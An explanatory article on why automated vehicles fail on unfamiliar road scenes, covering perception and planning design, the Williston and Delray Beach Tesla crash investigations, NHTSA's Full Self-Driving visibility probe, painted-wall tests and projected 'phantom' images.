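# How automated vehicles fail on unfamiliar road scenes, and how people compare

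## How automated vehicles perceive and decide, and what makes a scene unfamiliar

An automated vehicle uses software to steer, accelerate and brake for all or long stretches of a trip. Many private cars now have such a system, but the driver must keep watching the road. Robotaxis, such as those that the Alphabet company Waymo runs in Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin, carry passengers without a human driver. Engineers build much of the software by machine learning. They adjust a neural network until its output fits a large body of recorded driving, rather than writing a rule for every situation. This method works well in scenes that resemble the recordings. Since the first fatal crashes of the 2010s, people have disputed how well it works in other scenes and whether a human driver would do better in them.

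### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineers' association SAE International, describes the six levels usually used to classify automation, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the software can drive everywhere). Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, defines both in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), under which it collects crash reports. A Level 2 system, or driver assistance, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay fully and continuously engaged. A Level 4 system, or driverless system, does all the driving within certain limits and needs no person ready to take over.

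The SAE level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the freeway and Level 0 on a side street. SAE excludes automatic emergency braking from the scale because it intervenes only briefly.

The two levels also differ in their fallback, which is what happens when the system cannot continue normally. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international counterpart of the SAE document, makes the driver responsible for the fallback at Level 2. At Level 4 the system itself must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that can be on the shoulder or in the lane of travel. Fleet operators may also have remote staff who assist a stuck vehicle. The outcome in an unfamiliar scene therefore depends on the software and a watching driver at Level 2, and on the software and its fallback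 at Level 4.

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two examples, a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighborhood in good weather. The draft UN rules summarized in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, use the term in the same sense.

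Drivers can sometimes use an automated system outside its stated operating domain. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the US accident investigators' report on a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in a car using driver assistance, distinguishes "hard" constraints, which the software enforces, from "soft" ones, which the driver can ignore. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software let the driver use it on a road with ordinary junctions.

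### One obstacle through the processing chain

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design of automated vehicles module by module. If a car with this design approaches a broken-down van in the right-hand lane of a freeway at 100 km/h, separate pieces of software handle the van one after another.

An automated vehicle first collects data from its sensors. Cameras record brightness and color. Radar measures distance and closing speed from reflected radio waves, and lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. Waymo's cars use all three, while Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. A separate module compares the readings with a stored map to work out the car's position, and from that, whether a stopped van is in the car's lane or on the shoulder.

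A detector, usually a neural network, then searches the readings for objects and puts a box around each, with a confidence score. Boxes that score below a threshold drop out. Classification gives every remaining box a category such as car, truck, pedestrian or cyclist. Most of these recognizers are closed-set classifiers, which must assign everything to one of a fixed list, and in the textbook version the arithmetic forces the choice. The network computes a raw score z for each of n categories and turns the scores into probabilities:

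p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n))

These always add up to one, so nothing is left over for "none of the above".

An object detector usually treats anything outside the classes it was trained to recognize as background. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the training images, in which annotators marked only those classes, so the detector learned to ignore everything else. In the paper's tests, a detector with only ordinary training located between a quarter and three-fifths of the unfamiliar objects, depending on the image set. When the detector misses an object, the later modules receive no box for it and no indication that one is missing.

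Tracking links the boxes from successive moments into one object with a speed and a direction. The van's box stays at the same place on the map, so its speed is zero. Prediction extends each object's path several seconds ahead, and it depends on the object's category because a pedestrian, unlike a van, can step sideways. Planning compares possible paths for the car, penalizes those that come close to a collision, break a rule or jolt the passengers, and picks one, in this case either changing lanes or braking. Control turns the chosen path into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

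All this takes time, and the distance needed to stop shows how much depends on the early steps. If the car travels at speed v, the chain takes t seconds to start the braking, and the brakes slow the car at rate a, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

A car traveling at 100 km/h (27.8 meters per second) covers 14 meters during half a second of processing and another 55 meters while braking hard at 7 m/s², so it needs 69 meters to stop. If the detector first reports a stationary van at 60 meters and the car only brakes, it will hit the van at about 40 km/h even if every later module works perfectly.

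An advantage of the modular chain is that, after a failure, engineers can inspect each module's output to find the one that went wrong. Its weakness is in how the modules connect. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers may tune a detector for a score that has little to do with good planning, and that the planner works from a summary that has already discarded part of the sensor data.

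### End-to-end models

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a single trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path. In imitation, the simplest form of training, developers show the network a recorded scene, compare its path with the one a human driver took, and adjust the whole network to reduce the difference. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described the adjustment as running "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", as quoted by the pro-Tesla outlet Teslarati. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla moved its driver assistance to such a network in 2024 and dropped thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

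This means that no step has to identify the broken-down van as a van. If the training data include enough examples of drivers braking for stationary objects of many shapes, the network may brake for a shape that no annotator labeled. But once a model that learned by imitation strays from what the human drivers did, it enters states that are rare in the recordings, and Guan and colleagues describe how its errors can then compound until the car leaves its route or collides. Careful drivers seldom drift toward a stopped van, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

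The label "end-to-end" now covers very different systems. Guan and colleagues apply it to many systems that still produce maps and lists of objects internally, as long as those parts are trained to improve the final path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system, with a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and a slower vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, for complex reasoning about meaning. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the fast part breaks the scene into dozens of individual objects, while the slow part processes it as a whole. Waymo (2026) relies on both components together for rare, complicated situations.

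Companies disagree about how far to rely on end-to-end systems. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of such systems, and quotes Waymo's view that pure versions do not meet its safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Waymo competes with these firms, so its view is not neutral. Nebot and Berrio Perez, by contrast, expect large end-to-end models to cope better with new scenes because they have been trained on a far wider range of situations. That is more a reason to think fewer scenes will be unfamiliar to these models than a reason to think they will handle unfamiliar scenes well. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists the scarcity of data on rare situations among the main constraints on training them.

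### Out-of-distribution scenes and the long tail

A training set can be treated as a sample from a probability distribution. In the basic sense, a scene x is out-of-distribution when that distribution would almost never produce it, so that its probability p(x) is close to zero. Driving needs a wider sense that also covers scenes that look ordinary but require a different response from the one the training data pair with such scenes. In these cases p(x) is normal, but p(y | x), the probability of a response y given the scene, differs from that in the training data. For driving, "out-of-distribution" therefore means unlike the training data in appearance, arrangement or required behavior.

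Researchers often use a narrower definition. Ilyas and colleagues call an object out-of-distribution when its class is not on the detector's list. This definition includes a penguin in the road but not a truck in strange light.

"Out-of-distribution" is also easy to confuse with "outside the operational design domain". A sofa on a dry freeway at noon may be well inside a freeway system's domain but far from anything in its training data. Fog can be outside the domain but familiar from training, if an operator has recorded plenty of it and still keeps its cars off the road in those conditions. Since every developer has different data, a scene may be out-of-distribution for one company's cars and routine for another's.

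Unfamiliar scenes matter because of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and each occurs on average once in 100 million miles. A car would rarely meet any particular kind, but it would meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. After a fleet has recorded 100 million miles, the chance that a given kind has still not appeared is e⁻¹, or 37 percent. About 3,700 kinds would therefore be missing from the data, and a car would meet one of those about every 27,000 miles. Recording ten times as many miles would capture nearly all of them in this example, but on real roads some kinds are much rarer than others, and even a larger fleet would miss some of the rarest.

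### Five kinds of unfamiliarity

People use "unfamiliar" for several problems that arise at different points in the chain.

A familiar object can still be hard to see. In the usual account of the Williston crash, a pale trailer crossed the road under a bright sky, and the camera image had hardly any edge between the trailer and the sky. Trailers are common, and the training data may even contain many trucks in glare. If so, nothing about the scene is out-of-distribution, and the image holds too little information. Adding more object categories would not help, though a different type of sensor might.

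A lifelike picture contains plenty of visual information, all of it misleading. If a bus has a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its rear panel and the detector identifies it as a cyclist, the vehicle will probably brake needlessly. The consequences are much worse when the picture shows open road and is on a wall.

Some objects fit none of the software's categories, such as a bathtub that has slid off a trailer into the lane. Even if the bathtub is solid and well lit, the classifier may assign it to the nearest class, or the detector may mistake it for background. Missing it is worse, because a bathtub labeled "car" is at least treated as an obstacle. Software that only checks whether a space is occupied can avoid this problem, as long as its sensors register the object.

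A scene can be unfamiliar even when every object in it is known. Suppose a tow truck is pulling a car that faces backwards. The system may detect and label both vehicles correctly, but a prediction module that relies on cars usually travelling forwards may predict that the towed car will set off in the opposite direction. A list of the objects doesn't include the fact that one vehicle is towing the other.

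Finally, a scene can call for an action the system has never practiced. For example, a car on a one-lane street may have to mount the curb to make room for an ambulance behind it. The system might recognize the ambulance, the siren and the curb but still have no suitable path to choose from. A planner that considers only paths within the lane will not generate one over the curb, and a model trained by imitation has few recordings of people driving this way to learn from.

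A single incident can involve more than one of these, but it is useful to distinguish them because their remedies differ and we can learn little about one from evidence about another. If a vehicle crashes into a truck that its camera barely registered, we still don't know how the same software would handle a tow truck.

### The central argument

Critics of automated vehicles tend to draw on all five at once. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

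1. Roads keep producing new kinds of situation.
2. Learned systems are reliable only near their training data.
3. People respond adequately to situations that are new to them.

Therefore automated vehicles will fail in places where people would not.

All three premises appear in the engineering literature, even in work by people who reject the conclusion. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that the range of driving scenarios is effectively unbounded, and that a model trained by imitation can perform poorly where it has few or no examples. They mention rare situations "that human drivers handle intuitively and conservatively". But they also describe people as inconsistent and "statistically undertrained" in rare events, and they expect a second stage of training, on rare cases and in simulation, to make vehicles potentially safer than human drivers in those events.

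The argument also needs the unstated assumption that a vehicle that misreads a scene will act badly in it. A car that stopped for anything it could not identify might satisfy the first two premises and never hit an obstacle, although it could block a street or be hit from behind.

Judging whether an automated vehicle drives adequately or fails requires a standard, and regulators have started to write one. UN News (2026) reported in June that a new UN regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. The draft reached the Secretary-General on July 28, according to United Nations (2026), and governments have six months from the notice to object. A competent driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who are tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

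## Trucks against a bright sky: what the crash investigations found

In two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, a Tesla drove under the side of a truck crossing the road. Both times a driver assistance system was steering while a human was supposed to be watching. US investigators explained the 2016 crash mainly by what the system's makers had designed it to detect, although the crash became the standard example of a camera missing a pale trailer against a pale sky.

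### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A near Williston, a four-lane divided road with ordinary junctions. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for adaptive cruise control combined with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. He had set the speed to 74 mph, 9 above the limit. An oncoming tractor-trailer turned left across his lanes toward a side road. The car hit the right side of the trailer and passed underneath, which tore off the car's roof and killed its driver. The truck driver was unhurt.

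The NTSB found no sign in the car's recorded data that any of its systems had registered the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The cruise control maintained the car's speed, the collision warning did not sound and the automatic emergency brakes did not come on.

Tesla made the crash public on June 30, 2016, in a blog post titled "A Tragic Loss". According to the company, neither Autopilot nor the driver detected the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. Tesla was in effect blaming poor contrast. The trailer was an ordinary refrigerated one, and no documented crash appears to involve a truck painted to look like sky.

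The physical evidence neither confirms nor excludes Tesla's account. The weather was clear, the sun was high behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. But contrast can be poor without glare. The sun lit the side of the trailer facing the car, and a sunlit white panel can be nearly as bright as the sky. A picture from the car's camera might have settled the question, but the images NTSB recovered from the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event.

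### What the system could respond to

The investigators found that Tesla's system was "not designed to" identify a truck crossing the car's path. Its collision warning and emergency braking were built to detect slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane.

NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which closed the regulator's investigation PE16-007, explains how this limit arose in each sensor. The camera relied on an image-processing chip from the supplier Mobileye, which recognized vehicles using a large collection of pictures of their rear ends. The side of a trailer did not count as a true target in that collection. The radar was set up to detect vehicles moving along the same line as the car, but the trailer was crossing the car's path.

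With cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object in its path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle. In that case, the NTSB explains, the radar had to detect the object too.

Requiring two sensors to agree cuts down on false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor independently has a detection rate of 90 percent and reports an object that isn't there at one moment in 1,000. The two possible rules then compare as follows:

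| Rule | Real obstacles that trigger braking | Moments with needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an object | 99% | about 2 in 1,000 |
| Brake only if both report it | 81% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Needless hard braking on a highway can cause a rear-end crash, so engineers had a good reason to choose the stricter rule, especially since a driver was supposed to be watching. But the 81 percent figure holds only if the sensors' misses are independent. Neither sensor was designed to detect a crossing trailer, so when one missed it, the other was more likely to miss it too.

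Other manufacturers had accepted the same limit. NHTSA describes a research project that it sponsored and a group of carmakers carried out, with results reported in 2011. The prototypes could not respond reliably to crossing vehicles and usually recognized them very late or not at all. The project's engineers blamed the short time the target was in view, the difficulty of predicting the events before such a crash, and the risk of needless braking. After the Williston crash, NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several large suppliers whether this had changed. None said that its emergency braking in cars up to model year 2016 was designed to brake for crossing traffic.

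The regulator also ran track tests on a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300. Both cars approached stopped, slower and braking vehicles from behind. Testers repeated these runs in manual driving, with adaptive cruise control on, and with lane centering on as well. The cars avoided a crash in most of these runs. But neither car responded effectively when a realistic dummy vehicle crossed its path or turned left across it.

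These tests considerably weaken the bright-sky explanation. A car from another manufacturer failed in the same way, and both cars failed without a white trailer. Poor contrast may have made things worse at Williston, but the system would probably have failed even if the trailer had stood out clearly. NHTSA identified no defect, because the systems had performed as designed, though it added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

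The crash still fits the second premise of the central argument, that learned systems are reliable only near their training data. But the side of a trailer is one of the most common sights on an American highway, and it was out-of-distribution for this classifier because its developers had built it to recognize the backs of vehicles. We can learn little from the crash about how a network trained on trucks from every angle would handle a strange one.

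### How much time the driver had

The road near Williston rises to a crest west of the junction and then runs gently downhill toward it. NTSB calculated that the two drivers could see each other over 1,132 feet. At 74 mph, a car covers 108.5 feet per second:

1,132 ft ÷ 108.5 ft/s ≈ 10.4 s

This is an upper limit, because the truck started its turn only after the car had come over the crest. NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible to the Tesla driver for at least seven seconds.

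The stopping-distance formula from the previous section gives the distance that he needed. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 0.7 g (22.5 ft/s²) are reasonable assumptions for an alert driver on a dry road, although neither figure comes from the investigations:

d = 108.5 × 1.5 + 108.5² ÷ (2 × 22.5) ≈ 163 + 262 ≈ 425 ft

At full speed, the car covers 425 feet in 3.9 seconds. If the seven-second estimate is right, an alert driver could have hesitated for about three seconds and still stopped short of the truck. With a slower reaction of 2.5 seconds, he would have needed about 533 feet, which is still less than the distance available. The cruise control, braking at its maximum of 0.5 g, could have stopped the car within about 366 feet once it began braking. There was therefore enough distance to stop, provided that the driver or the car detected the truck early enough.

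A witness driving behind the truck watched the Tesla approach for several seconds and thought that its driver would need to slow down. The Tesla driver raised his cruise speed 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash and did not touch the controls again, either to brake or to steer. The NTSB attributed this to inattention caused by overreliance on the automation. The truck driver also had a clear view and a duty to give way, yet he pulled out.

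An attentive driver would very probably have avoided this crash. Every experienced driver knows the hazard of a truck turning across the road, so the comparison shows that people have practice with some common hazards that the software's makers had left out. It does not test the third premise, that people respond adequately to situations new to them.

### Delray Beach, 2019

Nearly three years later, a similar crash happened without a bright sky. At 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was traveling south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach at 69 mph, in a 55 mph zone. A truck coming out of a farm driveway rolled through a stop sign and crossed in front of the car at about 11 mph. The car went under the trailer and lost its roof, and its driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) reports that the crash happened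 27 minutes before sunrise and that there was no street lighting near the junction.

Darkness, like a bright sky, can hide a truck, but this time the investigators had about six seconds of video from the car's forward camera, and it shows the truck crossing the road ahead. The truck was therefore in the image, although spotting it is easier for a person watching a recording than for software running in the car.

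Tesla told the investigators that its vision system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck as an object or a threat. No object detected by the camera ever matched one in the radar data, and the emergency braking still required a match. The company also said it had not designed the collision warning or the emergency braking to activate for crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speed. This car was a newer model with more cameras than the one in the Williston crash, but the same design exclusion still applied.

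Tesla also disagreed with the investigators about who was responsible. The NTSB judged the road clearly outside Autopilot's operational design domain because 34 side roads and driveways met it within five miles. Tesla had argued in a related case that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it. Tesla considered Autopilot safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take over.

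An attentive driver had much less time here than at Williston. Security video shows that another car passed in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and that the truck started to cross after that. A car going 69 mph covers about 405 feet in four seconds. With the same assumptions as before, it needs about 380 feet to stop, so a driver who began to react only when the truck moved out would have had almost no room to spare. At the speed limit, stopping would have taken about 265 feet. The driver could also have slowed earlier, on seeing the truck roll toward the highway, or steered around it. NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action, but this driver did not brake or steer.

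### The overturned truck in Taiwan, 2020

On June 1, 2020, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a white box truck lying on its side across a freeway near Chiayi, Taiwan. No one was seriously hurt. There is less evidence than for the Florida crashes, mainly highway-camera video and press reports of what the driver told police. He reportedly said he had driver assistance on and was traveling at about 110 km/h. The video shows a puff of smoke, apparently from the tires, shortly before the impact. This suggests late braking, but it is unclear whether the driver or the car applied the brakes.

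The truck in this crash was stationary and directly in the car's lane, so crossing traffic played no part. The crash also happened on a freeway, the kind of road for which Tesla recommended Autosteer. Some design limits may still have applied. NHTSA noted in 2017 that Tesla had designed the system to avoid stationary objects in the car's path when cruise control was on, but the company's remark about high speeds in the Delray Beach case suggests that Tesla promised little at 110 km/h.

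An unfamiliar view is a more plausible cause here than in Florida. The approaching car faced the roof of the truck's cargo box, a large blank rectangle standing upright on the road, without the wheels, lights or license plate that mark the back of a vehicle. Few training images probably showed this view. The rectangle was also white, in morning light, so poor contrast may have contributed. Without the car's data, there is no way to separate these causes. The crash may have little in common with Williston beyond the white truck, although the two are often grouped together for that reason.

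### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Poor visibility is much better documented as a factor in an investigation of a newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is Tesla's more capable driver assistance system, which also handles city streets but is still Level 2. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began removing the forward radar from new cars in 2021 and later stopped using it in older ones. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, argued that vision had become so good that the radar only added noise.

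A camera-only system has no second sensor that can reveal what glare or fog has hidden. Tesla therefore added "degradation detection", software meant to notice when the cameras can no longer see well enough and to warn the driver. This matters because an object detector that reports nothing may be looking at an empty road or at a washed-out image. If p is the chance that a stopped car is ahead and r is the detection rate, then, leaving false alarms aside, the chance that a car is there despite an empty report is

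P(car | no report) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a car ahead is 1 percent before the sensors report. If the system detects 99 percent of cars in clear air, a report of no car lowers that chance to about 0.01 percent. If glare cuts the detection rate to 20 percent, the same report lowers it only to 0.8 percent. The automated car should then slow down or prompt the driver to take over, but it can do so only if its software registers that the detection rate has dropped.

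NHTSA began examining Tesla's FSD in reduced visibility in October 2024, after four crashes with the system in use. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The preliminary evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. It ended on March 18, 2026, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). That day, the agency opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Its opening notice, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes the suspected problem: the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

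By then NHTSA had linked nine incidents to the problem and was looking at six more. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving gets latest bit of scrutiny from NHTSA* (2026) quotes the agency's findings. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

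A warning that late helps little. According to the Williston figures, a driver at 74 mph who is already watching the road needs almost four seconds of travel to stop, and a driver who has to look up first needs more. In fog or glare, the driver may not be able to see the obstacle either.

Tesla changed the degradation detection after the fatal crash. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents. NHTSA also suspects that it has not heard of every crash, because Tesla said limits in its data and labeling kept the company from identifying crashes consistently. Reports also disagree about the known cases. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which relays Reuters, lists one fatal crash and two with injuries, while later coverage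 counts only one injury crash.

The nine crashes show that the detector can fail in ordinary bad conditions, but not how often it does. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many times FSD operated in glare or fog and either handled it or warned the driver in time. People also crash in fog, so these crashes alone do not show that the system is worse than a human driver.

The investigation still appears to be open, with no recall announced. In the latest known step, a letter of July 2, 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for more information about FSD's possible failure to alert drivers in time. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the American site Electrek, describes 24 requests with a deadline of August 12 and fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. One request concerns an internal Tesla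 document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". The agency reportedly thinks it may show what the company knew about the weaknesses of a camera-only system. Another concerns a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

Tesla says publicly that FSD requires an attentive driver who intervenes when necessary. Its answer to the July letter does not appear to be public, and little of what it told the agency earlier is public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the investigation's page and found that nearly all were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

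## Painted walls, printed pictures and other lookalikes

A car that relies on cameras alone has to work out every distance from images. A single image does not record distance, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can look the same. Software therefore estimates distance using clues from the rest of the scene, and a realistic enough picture of a road provides misleading clues.

### How cameras, lidar and radar obtain distance

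Research on human vision has identified many of these clues. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, list converging parallel lines, texture that becomes finer with distance, and near objects that partly hide far ones. Two further clues give a distance by simple geometry. If f is the camera's focal length in pixels, an object of known height H that fills h pixels of the image is at a distance of

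Z = f·H / h

If the camera sits at height Y above a flat road, an object that touches the road y pixels below the horizon is at a distance of

Z = f·Y / y

To find out which of these a trained network called MonoDepth used, van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into street photographs and varied their size and position separately. The network relied mainly on the point where the car met the road. When only the car's size changed, the estimated distance stayed the same. The network also needed a strong edge at that point. It did not reliably detect a fridge or a dog pasted onto the road, and when it missed one, its depth map showed flat road there. A wall painted with a continuation of the road down to its foot would have only a weak edge there. But MonoDepth is an old research network, and there is no public evidence that Tesla's software works the same way.

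Two cameras side by side can measure distance without relying on what the scene looks like. A point at distance Z appears at slightly different places in the two images, and the shift between them, the disparity, is

d = f·B / Z

where B is the gap between the cameras. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 30 centimeters, a wall 30 meters away shifts by 10 pixels and a car 90 meters away by about 3. If the gap is only 3 centimeters, the shifts shrink to 1 pixel and a third of a pixel, which are hard to tell apart in a noisy image. A single moving camera can make a similar comparison between successive images, because the car's own travel separates the viewpoints.

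Lidar and radar measure distance directly by timing echoes. A laser pulse returns from a wall 30 meters away after 200 billionths of a second, whatever picture is on the wall. Both sensors detect only surfaces that reflect enough of the signal back to them.

### A painted wall 30 meters away

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) toward a wall 30 meters ahead. The wall carries a painting of the road, including a parked car that appears to be 90 meters away. As the camera approaches a stationary object, the object's image grows at a relative rate of

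(dh/dt) / h = v / Z

The wall's image expands at 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5 per second, and so does everything painted on it, including the car. A real car 90 meters away would expand at only 15 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.17 per second. If both cars first appear 40 pixels wide, half a second later the painted one will be 53 pixels wide and the real one 44, a difference an ordinary camera can record.

The car has little time to use it. If processing takes half a second and the car brakes at 7 m/s², as in the earlier stopping examples, it needs about 24 meters to stop. It can travel only 6 meters farther, which takes about 0.4 seconds, before its software has to respond. Software that compares images from farther away has more time, but the expansion is slower at that distance.

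A trained network may still not use motion to judge distance, because training favors whatever reduces error on the recorded data. On ordinary roads, appearance and motion nearly always agree about distance, so the recordings do little to teach the network to favor motion when they conflict. Appearance is also often easier to use, since it works in a single frame, when the car is standing still, and straight ahead, where objects barely move in the image. The network can end up giving motion so little weight that a convincing picture overrides it.

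Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, tested depth software on painted surfaces, printed pictures and screens playing video, and counted the pixels whose estimated disparity was wrong by more than five pixels. Depth Anything V2, which works from one image, got 31 percent wrong. RAFT-Stereo, which explicitly matches points between images from two cameras, got 3 percent wrong. DUSt3R and VGGT can compare several views but still got about 37 percent wrong, which the paper attributes to a strong bias toward single-image clues.

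This is good evidence that a network can have access to the geometry and use it poorly, though the evidence comes from outside driving. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) point out in *The 3D Mirage* that the test scenes were mostly tabletops and indoor walls. Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on illusions before testing, which may have helped the stereo methods.

### Mark Rober's wall test and its repeats

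In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, tried the experiment with a real car. His wall was foam board covered with fabric, according to the motoring publisher Hagerty, and the fabric was printed with a photo of the road behind it. Rober drove a Tesla Model Y toward it at about 40 mph with Autopilot on. For comparison, he used a Lexus SUV fitted with Luminar lidar. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) reports that the Lexus stopped and the Tesla drove through the wall.

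Critics soon accused Rober of faking the result. Hawkins (2025), in *Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird*, reviews their objections. Some said Autopilot was off, but footage Rober released later shows it on a few seconds before the crash. That footage also shows a starting speed of 42 mph, instead of the 39 mph in the original video, so he probably filmed several takes. Luminar promoted the video on its website for a time, but Rober said the company had not paid him. The hole the Tesla left in the wall had a neat cartoon outline, which suggests that someone had cut it in advance.

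The Express Tribune (2025) reports that Autopilot also switched itself off just before the impact, 17 frames before by Rober's count. If the clip ran at 30 frames per second, the car was then about 10 meters from the wall. At 40 mph it needs about 23 meters to stop even with the brakes already on, so the shutoff does not excuse Autopilot, which was still on when the car passed the last point at which braking could have prevented the crash.

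A more serious objection is that the test did not isolate the effect of the sensor. The two cars ran different software, and Singh, in *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video Puts Tesla's FSD V13 to the Test*, could describe the Lexus software only as some sort of basic autonomy or safety software. The Tesla was running Autopilot, the older and simpler of the company's two driver assistance systems. Neither George nor Hawkins gives the generation of the Tesla's computer.

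Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test later that month with FSD on. He used two cars with different generations of Tesla's hardware, HW3 and HW4. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes several runs with each car on a closed course, toward a wall that a truck held up from behind.

| Test | Vehicle | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Tesla Model Y, cameras | Autopilot (Level 2) | Drove through the wall |
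| Rober | Lexus SUV with lidar | Unclear | Stopped |
| Paul | Tesla Model Y, HW3 cameras | FSD 12.5.4.2 (Level 2) | Driver had to brake in every run |
| Paul | Tesla Cybertruck, HW4 cameras | FSD 13.2.8 (Level 2) | Stopped by itself in every run |

The HW3 car registered the wall only when it was almost touching it, and Carscoops says the parking sensors, rather than the cameras, may have picked it up. The wall appeared on the Cybertruck's screen early in the approach.

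The Cybertruck had sharper cameras, a newer computer and newer software that processed the video at full resolution, so Paul's runs cannot show which of these made the difference. A switch to end-to-end driving probably does not explain it. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had introduced an end-to-end network for city driving well before the last versions of FSD 12.5, and the older car still failed to detect the wall.

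A handful of runs is also weak evidence of reliability. If the Cybertruck made five runs, a system that failed in 45 percent of such approaches would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all five. Runs at the same wall in similar light are not independent, so another picture or a cloudy day might have changed every result.

The tests show that a camera-based driver assistance system can miss a solid surface that looks like road, and that cameras alone can be enough for a system to stop for one. The tests don't provide a crash rate, and as Dnistran notes, drivers are extremely unlikely to meet such a wall.

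### Reacting to things that are not there

Pictures can also make a car brake when nothing is in its way. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's computer. They also tested the Mobileye 630, which warns drivers but doesn't steer or brake. They call an image without depth a "phantom" if a driver assistance system treats it as a real object. Tesla's Autopilot braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road, and it stopped the car in the middle of a road after a stop sign appeared briefly in a billboard advertisement. The Mobileye device gave false notifications of road signs.

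Accounts differ on how brief the image could be. The researchers' summary gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla. A news report quoted by the security writer Schneier in *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* gives 420 milliseconds to trigger the Tesla reliably and 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye device.

The Tesla in these experiments had radar, which should have received no echo from a pedestrian made of light. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, treating a recognized pedestrian as real even when no other sensor confirms it. Requiring radar confirmation, as the Williston car did for objects that its camera could not classify, would have prevented many phantom stops.

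The researchers also built a phantom detector that uses only the camera. It uses four small networks to assess an object's light, context, surface and depth, then combines their results. In their tests, it achieved a detection rate of 99.4 percent with no false alarms. The images therefore contained enough information to identify the phantoms, but tests on the researchers' own data don't show how well such a detector would work on millions of cars.

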